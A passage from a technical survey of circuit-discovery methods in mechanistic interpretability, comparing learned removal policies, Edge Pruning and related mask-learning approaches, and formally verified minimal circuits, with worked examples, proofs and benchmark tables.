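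The experiments also don't show how much the greedy search itself contributed, because Li and colleagues never compared it with choosing the best individual heads from the same pool by the same score. They acknowledge this limitation.

### A learned removal policy

In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) tried to learn a removal procedure that would work for new tasks. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network, the policy, to choose which edges to remove from GPT-2 small. The policy starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step, it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. One forward pass then measures the result. Training rewards the policy for making the circuit smaller and penalizes it heavily if faithfulness falls below a target.

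Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours (four variants each of the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks) and tested it on seven others. The target in the comparison below is a faithfulness of at least 0.9, where faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the divergence with every edge corrupted. EAP-IG scores edges by their effect on the logit difference and selects them greedily, so selection needs no forward passes.

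| Behaviour | ACDC, edges | ACDC, passes | EAP-IG greedy, edges | MechRL, edges | MechRL, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 (0.89) | 2,448 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 | 2,422 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | Not reached | 290 | 2,446 |
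| Country and capital | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | Not reached | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 2,000 | 700 | 2,551 |

Numbers in brackets give the faithfulness of circuits that fell short of 0.9.

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. On countries and capitals, its faithfulness never exceeded 0.72 at the three thresholds tried. The circuits compared are only roughly matched in faithfulness. On the indirect-object task, for example, MechRL's circuit reached 0.96 and ACDC's 0.90, so MechRL's circuit may be larger partly because it is more faithful. But ACDC's greater-than circuit has less than a fifth as many edges as MechRL's, and a 0.04 difference in faithfulness seems unlikely to explain that.

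MechRL uses fewer passes because it can remove up to 30 edges before measuring again. But if faithfulness drops after a large cut, the measurement doesn't show which of the removed edges mattered, and the policy can't restore any of them.

Measuring sets of edges still improved on the original ranking. For nine of the ten behaviours, the policy's circuit was at least as faithful as a circuit made of the same number of top-scoring EAP-IG edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept were outside that top-scoring set, and deleting them lowered faithfulness in nine cases.

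The figure of about 2,500 passes per behaviour excludes the roughly 600,000 passes used to train the policy. For behaviours the policy hadn't seen, the circuits in the comparison also needed about 40,000 passes of extra training each, more than ACDC used on any behaviour. Without this extra training, the policy would use roughly 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC's average, so it would take about 100 new behaviours to make up for the original training. Its circuits would also be larger and, for most behaviours, less faithful.

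The policy searches only the starting set of 3,000 edges, so it can never recover an edge that EAP-IG left out. Khadka excluded the induction task, which involves repeating earlier text, because a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small required about 16,000 candidate edges, too many for the policy to search.

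## Learning a mask over all edges at once

A step-by-step search fixes each decision before testing the next one. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues instead give every edge a mask, an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and use gradient descent to adjust all the masks at once. The masks become yes-or-no choices only at the end. Subnetwork probing, a method from 2021, had already learned masks over a model's weights. When Conmy and colleagues tried a version that masks nodes, it did worse than ACDC.

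### The objective

Edge Pruning leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the definition of F(S), an edge e from u to v carries either its clean message z_u or its corrupted message z′_u. Edge Pruning replaces this choice with the edge's mask m_e, so the edge carries m_e·z_u + (1 − m_e)·z′_u. At m_e = 0.5, this is an even blend of the two. Every node now needs its own weighted sum of the earlier outputs, so the modified model uses a lot of memory to store those outputs separately instead of adding them to one residual stream.

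To push the masks towards 0 or 1, Edge Pruning draws them at random at every training step from the hard-concrete distribution. Each edge has a learned parameter θ_e, and r is a random number between 0 and 1:

s_e = σ( [log r − log(1 − r) + θ_e] / β ),

m_e = min(1, max(0, 1.2·s_e − 0.1)).

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is usually about 2/3. The second line stretches this range slightly, then clips values to between 0 and 1, so many draws are exactly 0 or 1. At θ_e = 0, the mask is exactly 0 in 17% of draws and exactly 1 in another 17%. At θ_e = 3, it is 0 in 1% of draws and 1 in 80%. For a fixed r, the mask is a function of θ_e, so gradients can pass through it.

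Training then looks for

min over θ, max over λ₁ and λ₂, of E[ KL(full model ‖ masked model) ] + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

The expectation E is over prompts and random draws, s is the current sparsity (the share of edges switched off), and t is the target sparsity. Gradient descent on θ lowers the total, while gradient ascent on λ₁ and λ₂ raises the penalty for missing the target. In GPT-2 small, training takes 3,000 steps, and t rises steadily from zero over the first 2,500.

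Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node. A node's mask multiplies the masks of all its outgoing edges, so it can remove many edges at once. To round the masks at the end, they search for the threshold that keeps a share of edges equal to the average mask value. This threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Gradients that depend on the other masks

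The gradient of the loss L with respect to one mask is

∂L/∂m_e = (z_u − z′_u) · ∇_v L(current masks).

The slope for each edge's mask is an EAP score with the sign reversed, but EAP computes its scores in the clean run, where every edge is on. Edge Pruning computes the slope with all the other masks at their current values, so each training step rescores every edge given the current circuit. In the OR network, where EAP scores both edges zero, the slope for a rises as b's mask falls, so the search can account for a redundant edge becoming necessary.

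A gradient is still only a local measurement. Suppose the AND network has to pay 0.3 for each edge it uses, so that the search maximises

J(a,b) = ab − 0.3(a + b).

The gradient on a is b − 0.3, and the gradient on b is a − 0.3, so each mask shrinks while the other is below 0.3. If both masks start at 0.2, both gradients are −0.1, and the masks shrink to 0, which gives the empty circuit, with a value of 0. If both start at 0.5, both gradients are +0.2, and the masks grow to 1, which gives the full circuit, with a value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With small steps, the search reaches the better circuit only if the two starting values add up to more than 0.6.

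Edge Pruning's rising target reduces this risk because there is little pressure to remove edges early in training. But starting from the full circuit can cause the opposite error. With both masks at 1 and a penalty of c per edge, each gradient is 1 − c, so both edges stay until c exceeds 1. Together they contribute 1 and incur a penalty of 2c, so removing both would be better once c exceeds 0.5.

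These failures don't depend on blending messages. Suppose instead that each edge is independently either fully on, with some probability, or fully off. The expected value of F and the expected penalty both change linearly with each edge's probability when the others are fixed. Starting from any set of probabilities, we can therefore move each in turn to the better of 0 and 1 without lowering the expected total. So some optimum always consists of whole edges.

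Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find that global optimum, because the expected total may not be concave. For AND, the expected total is again ab − 0.3(a + b), where a and b are now probabilities, and the same two starting points lead to the same two circuits. Halfway between the empty and full circuits, the total is 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05. This is below 0.2, the average of the totals at the two ends, so the function is not concave.

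In the OR network with the same penalty per edge, the gradient on a is 0.7 − b. If the two masks start equal, they settle at 0.7 each, which gives an objective of 0.49. Keeping one whole edge and dropping the other would give 0.7, while rounding both masks up to 1 gives only 0.4. In practice, random draws would usually break the tie, because any small difference between the masks grows until only one edge is left.

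Blending can also make the masked model behave differently from the rounded circuit. Suppose each of two edges contributes min(2m, 1), where m is its mask value, so half of an edge's signal is enough for its full effect. If the mask values can sum to at most 1, setting both to 0.5 gives a total contribution of 2, but a rounded circuit can keep only one edge, which contributes 1. Hard-concrete sampling reduces this problem when most draws are exactly 0 or 1, but doesn't rule it out.

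DiscoGP, a related method used for much of *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), fully keeps or fully removes each edge in the forward pass instead of blending, but calculates gradients as if the masks were continuous. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses a similar step function for nodes. After training the masks, it adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit exactly meets a target loss, so the final size depends on the circuit's measured loss. On that study's specially trained sparse models, learned masks found much smaller circuits than attribution scores did at every target loss.

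### Edge Pruning against ACDC and EAP

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 small, using separate prompts for discovery and testing. Edge Pruning had its clearest advantage on the greater-than task and on a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. On the indirect-object task, its circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. On the single-template version of that task and on a task about gendered pronouns, the methods performed similarly except at high sparsity.

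The table shows how the methods' results changed with more examples on the 30-template task. Each circuit keeps about 3.4% of the edges, and all runs used one H100 GPU.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Seconds | KL, 400 examples | Seconds | KL, 100,000 examples | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | 0.88 | 40,759 | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.66 | 43 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.22 | 2,931 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

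Only Edge Pruning did better than the KL of about 0.69 that choosing at random between the two names would give. It trains on KL, which gives it an advantage on this measure, but its circuits also performed the tasks better. However, the comparison used plain EAP rather than EAP-IG, and EAP's result depends heavily on circuit size. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair et al., 2025) later reported a logit difference of 3.13 for EAP and 3.48 for Edge Pruning in circuits with about 6% of the edges.

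Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with dataset size because it always takes 3,000 steps of 32 examples. It therefore uses each example about 480 times in a dataset of 200, but most examples only once in a dataset of 100,000. *PAHQ* (2025) points out that these running times don't show how long training to convergence would take on a large dataset, and leaves Edge Pruning out of its main comparison partly for this reason. Bhaskar and colleagues also say that more passes through the data would increase the time proportionally. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask learning were both among the best approaches on MIB, which has more varied tasks and models.

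Edge Pruning also recovered every edge of two known circuits in transformers compiled with Tracr. One program calculates the share of x's so far in a sequence, and the other reverses a list. The list-reversal circuit needed 6,000 steps and careful tuning of the sparsity penalty, while the other needed 720 steps. Because such programs rarely involve interacting components, this is weak evidence that the method can handle interaction. Edge Pruning matched the hand-built circuits in GPT-2 small slightly better than ACDC did on the indirect-object task (an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 versus 0.81) and slightly worse on greater-than (0.92 versus 0.96).

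Bhaskar and colleagues also compared the effect of removing each circuit edge from the full model with the effect of removing it from the circuit. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some edges that had no effect in the model had a small effect in the circuit. They suggest that the circuit may lack backup components that compensate for the removed edge in the full model.

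### Larger models

The largest model in that study was CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. It evaluated expressions such as "(True and False) or True", either from an instruction or after three worked examples. With the instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25% of the answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. With examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges got 87.25%, and the full model got 89.25%. Each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on about 90% of prompts, so each was right on some prompts that the full model got wrong. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

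Most of that memory is used to mask edges. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) instead put hard-concrete masks on nodes, from whole attention and MLP blocks down to single neurons. In GPT-2 small, this took 6.3 GB of memory and 350 seconds, compared with 33.4 GB and 2,756 seconds for Edge Pruning. They could therefore run it on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU. The method removed more than 90% of the attention heads on both the indirect-object and the pronoun task, but at most 41% of the MLP blocks.

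Node masks do not show which of the remaining components pass information to each other. They also match GPT-2 small less closely than edge masks do. On the indirect-object task, the node circuit had a KL divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning, although both got about 95% of the answers right.

More recent work does not always use larger models. Chen and colleagues report their main 2026 results on GPT-2 because it is the only model supported by all the earlier methods they compare. Each new behaviour also requires a new training run because, as Khadka notes, a mask learned for one behaviour doesn't carry over to another.

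### Noise instead of corrupted prompts

Edge Pruning needs a corrupted version of every prompt. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replace the corrupted message with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the component's normal output across a batch:

message = w·z_u + (1 − w)·noise.

Training learns a weight w between 0 and 1 for every edge, or for every head in a node-level version. The objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing a signal while keeping what is relevant to a target. Ideally, it would minimise

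−I(Y; C) + β·I(G; C),

where I is mutual information, Y is the model's output, C is the circuit and G is the full network. The weight β here sets the strength of compression. Neither term can be calculated directly. The method minimises the KL divergence between the two models' outputs in place of the first term, and an upper bound on the information that passes through the noisy network in place of the second. It then keeps the k edges with the largest weights.

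This final step is top-k selection, but the scores come from training all the edges together. The weights can still be misleading, because they are learned in a network where many edges pass partial messages, while the final circuit passes each message fully or not at all.

In GPT-2 small, Bian and colleagues found better edge circuits than ACDC and EAP did on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. They did not compare their edge circuits with Edge Pruning's. At the level of heads, ACDC did better than their method on small greater-than circuits and matched the hand-built greater-than circuit more closely.

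On the greater-than task, replacing IBCircuit's noise weights with hard-concrete masks improved task performance in circuits of fewer than about 45 nodes and worsened it in larger ones. Replacing its information penalty with the one from subnetwork probing, which penalizes the probability that a mask is not zero, matched the original method's performance only in circuits of fewer than 20 nodes. In GPT-2 XL, IBCircuit reached a higher logit difference than EAP when circuits kept 30,000 to 70,000 of the model's 2.2 million edges.

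The noise also changes which edges the circuit needs. Corrupted prompts leave intact any message that is the same in both runs. Noise destroys these messages too, so training can favor keeping their edges. But Bian and colleagues evaluate their circuits by patching in outputs from corrupted prompts, where keeping these edges makes no difference. A circuit trained with noise may therefore use part of its edge budget on edges that don't improve its evaluation score.

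### Screening the edges first

Gu and colleagues tried to make Edge Pruning faster by first removing most of the unpromising edges. Their method scores the edges by EAP and discards those with low absolute scores. It then uses the scores of the remaining edges to set their starting masks and runs Edge Pruning on those edges.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, screening reduced the running time by 46%, from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds. The circuits kept about 6% of the edges with or without screening. Their KL was almost the same (0.188 with screening and 0.190 without), while the logit difference fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.42.

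Screening is risky because it uses the single-edge scores that mask learning is meant to improve on. In the OR network, the screen could drop both edges, and training cannot restore them. A low threshold protects edges with small scores, but not edges that score zero because they have a backup. The starting masks can also matter. If low-scoring edges start with low masks, two edges that work only together may start at values from which training shrinks both masks, as in the AND example.

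Gu and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold, and they report that four S-inhibition heads survived the whole procedure, while EAP alone lost some of them at high sparsity. This is encouraging, but redundant heads would be a better test of the screen because even their exact noising scores are low. The S-inhibition heads work in series with the name movers, and exact noising scored one of them above every name mover, so EAP's low scores for such heads may come largely from poor gradient estimates. The experiment covered one task and one model, and Gu and colleagues had not tuned the threshold.

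Screening can use jointly learned masks instead of single-edge scores. Haider and colleagues first learned masks over nodes, then pruned the edges between the remaining nodes. On the indirect-object task, the second stage cut the share of edges kept from 6.6% to 2.9% and needed only another 1.3 GB of memory. KL fell from 0.64 to 0.63, while accuracy dropped from 98.4% to 96.1%. The node stage can still discard something the final circuit needs, but it evaluates nodes with the other masks in place.

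### Seeds, targets and replacement values

Edge Pruning finds circuits of similar quality but with different edges when run with different random seeds. Bhaskar and colleagues ran 12 seeds on each of three tasks. On the indirect-object task, KL stayed between about 0.27 and 0.31, but the Jaccard index for pairs of circuits ranged from about 0.52 to 0.64. On the pronoun task, the index was 0.50 or lower for nearly all pairs. The researchers suggest that some components may be vital while others are redundant.

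How much the circuits vary depends on the loss. Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of indirect-object circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.34 when Edge Pruning minimised KL, and 0.064 when it minimised a loss on the task's answer alone. The task-loss circuits were also smaller, averaging 320 edges instead of 499, and slightly more accurate. KL covers the whole vocabulary, so minimising it favours edges that help match the rest of the model's output. This probably leaves fewer equally good circuits. Node masks were more repeatable in Haider and colleagues' test on Llama 3.2-1B, where runs with five different seeds kept largely the same attention heads.

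Setting the sparsity target takes some trial and error. Training usually stops just short of the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues set it as high as 1.1, even though a target of 1 already means removing every edge. For node masks, they chose a separate target for each task based on a few pilot runs. Finding a circuit of a different size normally requires another run, as it does with ACDC. Haider and colleagues instead use a fixed sparsity weight between 0 and 1. Performance stayed stable up to a weight of about 0.975 in GPT-2 small and 0.85 in Llama 3.2-1B, then fell sharply. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, mask learning avoids ACDC's dependence on the order of the edges but requires choosing a sparsity weight, a learning rate and starting masks.

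The replacement values affect every gradient in the training run. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that replacing a component's output deletes information about the prompt and can also feed later components misleading or inconsistent information. To reduce the second effect, they replace the output with whatever constant gives the lowest average loss. On the indirect-object task, the median component's loss with this constant was 11% of its loss with zeros, 33% of its loss with the component's average output, and 89% of its loss with corrupted prompts. Most of the damage from zeros therefore comes from the second effect, so a mask-learning method that uses zeros may keep an edge mainly because switching it off would disrupt later components.

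Haider and colleagues warn that training with zeros or averages may also find a new way to do the task instead of the one the model normally uses. Their results for DiscoGP, which uses zeros, are consistent with this. Its indirect-object circuit chose the right name 93% of the time, with a logit difference of 8.75, more than twice the full model's usual value. But its KL from the full model was 6.7, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning. DiscoGP trains for the task's answer rather than the whole output distribution, so the zeros are probably not the only cause of this mismatch.

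## Circuits with proved guarantees

Researchers test the circuits they find with learned masks or greedy search on a sample of prompts. These tests can't show that a circuit would still match the model on slightly different inputs, or that no smaller circuit would work. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) set out to prove both kinds of claim for small image networks. Their circuits are sets of neurons or convolutional filters instead of edges, but their arguments about minimality apply to any kind of component.

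### Four kinds of minimality

These arguments need a faithfulness test that a circuit either passes or fails. The test might require, for instance, that the KL divergence from the full model stays below a threshold. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the kinds of minimality with six components, which take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

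where ⊕ is XOR. The network combines all six by XOR. The duplicates cancel, so its output is x₂. A circuit passes if it also outputs x₂ for all four inputs, with 0 in place of each missing component. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 pass.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement, besides passing | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component makes it fail | All six components | 16 |
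| Locally minimal | Removing any one component makes it fail | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it fail | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | 1 |

In {v₁, v₂, v₃}, no single component can be removed, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together because they cancel out. In {v₂, v₄}, no component or group of components can be removed, yet the circuit is twice the size of {v₁}. Hadad and colleagues present {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one component changes the output. The full network is a correct example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, since v₆ can be removed but v₁ can't.

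### How many tests each kind takes

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced quasi-minimality and a fast way to reach it. The method puts the components in some order and considers removing the first one, the first two, and so on. The test passes when none are removed and fails when all are removed, so at some point one more removal must turn a pass into a failure. Binary search finds such a point by repeatedly testing the middle of the range and keeping the half whose ends give different results.

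The other two procedures remove components one at a time. The first makes a single pass, trying each component once and removing it if the remaining circuit still meets the error limit. This is close to ACDC, except that the limit applies to the circuit's total error rather than to each increase. A component kept during the pass may become removable after later removals, so the second, exhaustive procedure repeats the pass until no more components can be removed.

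| Procedure | Guarantee for any test | Tests for n components | 34 neurons | Edges of GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | About log₂ n | 6 | 15 |
| Single pass | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit on the way | n | 34 | 32,491 |
| Repeated passes | Locally minimal | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | 595 | 528 million |

More tests don't always give a smaller circuit. Suppose binary search and a single pass both start from v₆ in the XOR network. Binary search first removes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together, which passes, then tries removing v₃ as well, which fails. It returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} after two tests. The single pass removes v₆ but then can't remove any other single component. It returns five components after six tests, and repeating the pass doesn't remove any more.

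### Components that can only go together

To prove that none of these procedures is sure to reach a subset-minimal circuit, Hadad and colleagues use a network with three hidden nodes, one for each term of

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, with x between 0 and 1.

Removing a node replaces its value with zero:

| Removed | Output | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU node | 0 | 1 |
| Second ReLU node | 2x | 1 |
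| The node for x | 0 | 1 |
| Both ReLU nodes | x | 0 |

With any tolerance below 1, the first removal always fails, so both one-at-a-time procedures return the whole network, even though one hidden node would have been enough. Adding more cancelling pairs can make this gap arbitrarily large. With 99 more pairs, the network has 201 hidden nodes, and none can be removed alone. Every measurement here is exact and takes the current circuit into account, so neither better scores nor remeasuring would help. The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small also push in opposite directions, though they don't cancel exactly.

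### Why a monotone test makes one pass enough

A test is monotone if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. With a monotone test, a single pass in any order ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

The proof is short. Let C be the circuit that the pass returns, and suppose that some smaller circuit C′ inside C also passes. Choose a component c that is in C but not in C′. When the pass tried to remove c, the circuit at that moment, D, contained everything now in C and perhaps more. The removal must have failed, since c is still there. But

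C′ ⊆ C∖{c} ⊆ D∖{c},

and C′ passes, so by monotonicity D∖{c} passes as well. This contradicts the failed removal, so no such C′ exists.

The proof doesn't apply to the ReLU network because the network's test isn't monotone. The node for x passes the test alone, but adding one of the ReLU nodes makes the circuit fail.

A subset-minimal circuit may still not be the smallest, even when the test is monotone. Suppose a circuit passes the test whenever it contains a, or both b and c. If the pass tries removing a first, it succeeds because b and c remain, and it must then keep both. If it tries b first, it ends with a alone.

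### When a test is monotone

Ordinary faithfulness tests violate the condition because some components lower the logit difference. Suppose three components contribute 3, 1 and −1 to the logit difference, and a circuit passes if it comes within 0.5 of the full model's 3. The first component passes alone. Adding the third lowers the total to 2, which fails, and then adding the second brings it back to 3, which passes. Completeness criteria can also violate the condition. Niels and Iván's *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that, under the definitions of Wang and colleagues, removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete. It also shows that even when a circuit is faithful, complete and minimal, a smaller one can meet all three criteria.

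Hadad and colleagues get monotonicity from a stricter test. Instead of one fixed replacement value for each missing component, it uses every value that a region of inputs can produce. Let Z be the region of inputs on which the circuit must match the model, and Z′ the region that supplies the patches. A circuit C passes if, for every z in Z and every z′ in Z′,

|f_C(z, with the components outside C set to their values on z′) − f(z)| ≤ δ,

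where f is the full network, f_C is the circuit and δ is the tolerance.

This test is monotone if Z′ contains Z and the values that Z′ produces are closed under recombination. That is, if one input in Z′ gives some components their values and another input gives other components theirs, some single input in Z′ gives all of those values at once.

Adding a component c to a passing circuit replaces c's patched value with one computed during the run. If c could also have received that value as a patch, alongside the patches on the other components, then the smaller circuit has already passed with this combination. The larger circuit therefore can't produce any output that the smaller one couldn't, so its worst error is no larger.

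The ReLU network shows that covering the inputs isn't enough. Let Z and Z′ both be the interval from 0 to 1. The two ReLU nodes always receive the same patched value and cancel, so the node for x passes the test on its own. Adding the first ReLU node breaks this circuit, because the output becomes 2x − z′, which is 2 instead of 1 when x = 1 and z′ = 0. No input gives one ReLU node the value 1 and the other 0, so the values aren't closed under recombination. If the test allowed such combinations, the node for x would also fail on its own, since its output could be x + 1. The test would then be monotone, but only the full network would pass it.

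Closure is a very strong condition because, in a layered network, the first layer's values determine the second layer's. No input can combine one image's first-layer values with another image's second-layer values unless both images produce the same second-layer values. Taken literally, the condition excludes any network whose second layer varies over Z′. All four networks in the experiments have components in more than one layer, and Hadad and colleagues report no check of the condition. Closure is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, so their test may still be monotone in practice, though the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

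One could build closure into the test by letting each missing component vary independently over an interval that covers every value it could compute from its own inputs. More combinations of patches would make the test harder to pass, so circuits would tend to grow. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured a similar effect for a related question, which of a classifier's inputs one can discard without changing any decision. There is a single smallest set of inputs to keep if every combination of input values can occur, but there may be several if some combinations never occur. For a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, 11 blocks were enough on the 510 distinct held-out images, but 15 were necessary when all combinations of block values were considered.

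### Blocking sets and a lower bound on size

If the test is monotone, one can also ask how much larger a circuit is than the smallest one that passes. Hadad and colleagues do this with blocking sets, which are groups of components that share at least one member with every passing circuit. Under monotonicity, these are exactly the groups whose removal makes the full model fail the test.

A passing circuit must therefore contain at least one member of every blocking set. If it contained no member of some blocking set, it would lie within the components left after removing that set, and by monotonicity those would pass too. A collection that includes a member of every set in a family is called a hitting set. The smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is the smallest passing circuit.

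The algorithm looks for blocking sets in order of size:

1. Remove each single component from the full model, then each pair, then each triple, and record which removals make it fail. Skip groups that contain a blocking set already found.
2. After each size, use a solver to find the smallest hitting set of the blocking sets so far.
3. If that hitting set passes the faithfulness test, stop. It is a smallest circuit.

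When it doesn't pass, its size is still a lower bound, because every passing circuit has to hit at least these blocking sets.

In the example where a circuit needs a, or both b and c, no single component is a blocking set. The only pairs whose removal makes the model fail are {a, b} and {a, c}. The smallest set containing a component from each pair is {a}, which passes. The algorithm has found the circuit that the single pass missed when it tried removing a first.

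Redundancy weakens the bound if the search for blocking sets stops early. When any one of four components can do a job, the only blocking set for that job contains all four. A search that stops at sets of three misses it, so the bound doesn't account for the fact that every passing circuit needs at least one of the four.

The bound also depends on monotonicity. In the ReLU network with zeros as replacement values, removing any one of the three hidden nodes makes the full model fail, so the algorithm would record each node as a blocking set. These records would be wrong, because the node for x passes without either ReLU node, and the first ReLU node passes without the node for x. The smallest hitting set of the recorded sets contains all three nodes and passes, so the algorithm would return it as the smallest circuit, although one node is enough.

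### Verified circuits in four vision networks

To check a region of inputs, Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that outputs both sets of logits. The verification program α,β-CROWN then bounds the difference between the two sets over the region, and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. A proof therefore covers every image in the region, including untested ones.

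The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from runway images (TaxiNet). For each group of three images, a single pass with zeros as replacement values produced two circuits. The sampled circuit had to keep the correct class's logit within δ of the full model's on those three images, while the verified circuit had to do so on every image whose pixels each differ by at most a small ε from those of one of the three. TaxiNet has a single numerical output, which is used in place of the logit.

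| Network | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: seconds | Verified: size | Verified: robust | Verified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 15.8 | 100% | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 29.6 | 100% | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 100% | 180 |

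"Robust" means the verifier proved the match for the whole region. The verified circuits must score 100% because the search removed a component only when the proof still held. The informative figures are the low rates for the sampled circuits and the modest growth in size, 16% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on MNIST.

Some of the sampled circuits' weakness probably comes from the search, which removes components until the error on the three images is close to the limit. A small change to an image can then push the error over the limit. Sampling with a tighter limit and verifying only the final circuit at the looser one would take less compute, but the experiments don't test this.

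The number of neurons a verified circuit needs depends on the size of the region and on what the circuit must preserve. On MNIST with ε = 0.05, five times the main setting, the verified circuits kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, and none of the sampled circuits was robust. When a circuit only had to preserve half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, the verified MNIST circuits needed about 12 neurons, while 73% of the sampled ones were robust with about 5.

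Another set of experiments held the input fixed and varied the patches. On MNIST, circuits found with zeros as replacement values had 20.0 neurons and were robust to the patches in 58.0% of cases. With average values, they had 19.2 neurons and were robust in 55.7%. The verified circuits had a stricter guarantee but were smaller, at 17.0 neurons, because the patches came from images almost identical to the original. A neuron whose value hardly changes between such images can be left out of the circuit, however much the model depends on it. If the region shrank to just the original image, the patches would equal the original values and even an empty circuit would pass. This nearly happened in a later experiment, where one search returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded. Patching from corrupted prompts is a different test, because those prompts differ from the original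 in the information that matters for the task.

In the minimality experiment, the test covered inputs and patches together on 50 single MNIST images. The search for blocking sets was limited to groups of up to three neurons, and 34 neurons form 6,579 such groups. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, and some circuits from a single pass matched it. Some hitting sets passed the test themselves, which proves that no smaller circuit exists if the test is monotone. Binary search was fastest but left larger circuits than the single pass, and the hitting-set method was slowest.

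The largest of these networks has 72 components, and verifying a circuit for one group of images took about 50 minutes, or roughly 41 seconds per component. At the same speed, one pass over the edges of GPT-2 small would take 15 days, and each query would be far harder. Exact verification is NP-hard even for ReLU networks, and Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges. Queries also had a time limit, usually 45 seconds. If the search keeps a component because its query timed out, the circuit is still certified but may not be minimal.

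The region to verify is also less clear for language models. Small changes to pixels produce other plausible images, but a small region around a name's embedding may contain no other name, so a proof over that region may not cover any other prompt. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks to guarantee instead that the circuit stays stable when the examples used to find it change.

### Which problems are hard

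Even without verification, finding a small circuit can be hard. Adolfi and colleagues studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons. In their basic problem, a circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are absent. These are some of the problems they classified:

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for one given input? | NP-complete |
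| Is there one that is sufficient for every possible input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does the output for one input survive the removal of any k neurons? | coNP-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit for one input | Polynomial time |
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size for one input | Open |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, here by running the circuit once, but no known algorithm finds an answer efficiently in every case. The version for all inputs is harder because even checking a proposed circuit means comparing it with the model on every input. For the coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check, but showing that none exists is hard.

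The last row is open even though testing a circuit on one input takes a single run. Repeated passes reach a locally minimal circuit efficiently, but cancelling groups like the ReLU pair can keep it from being subset-minimal. A monotone test would remove this obstacle, but in the work of Hadad and colleagues each test is itself difficult because it has to cover a whole region of inputs and patches.

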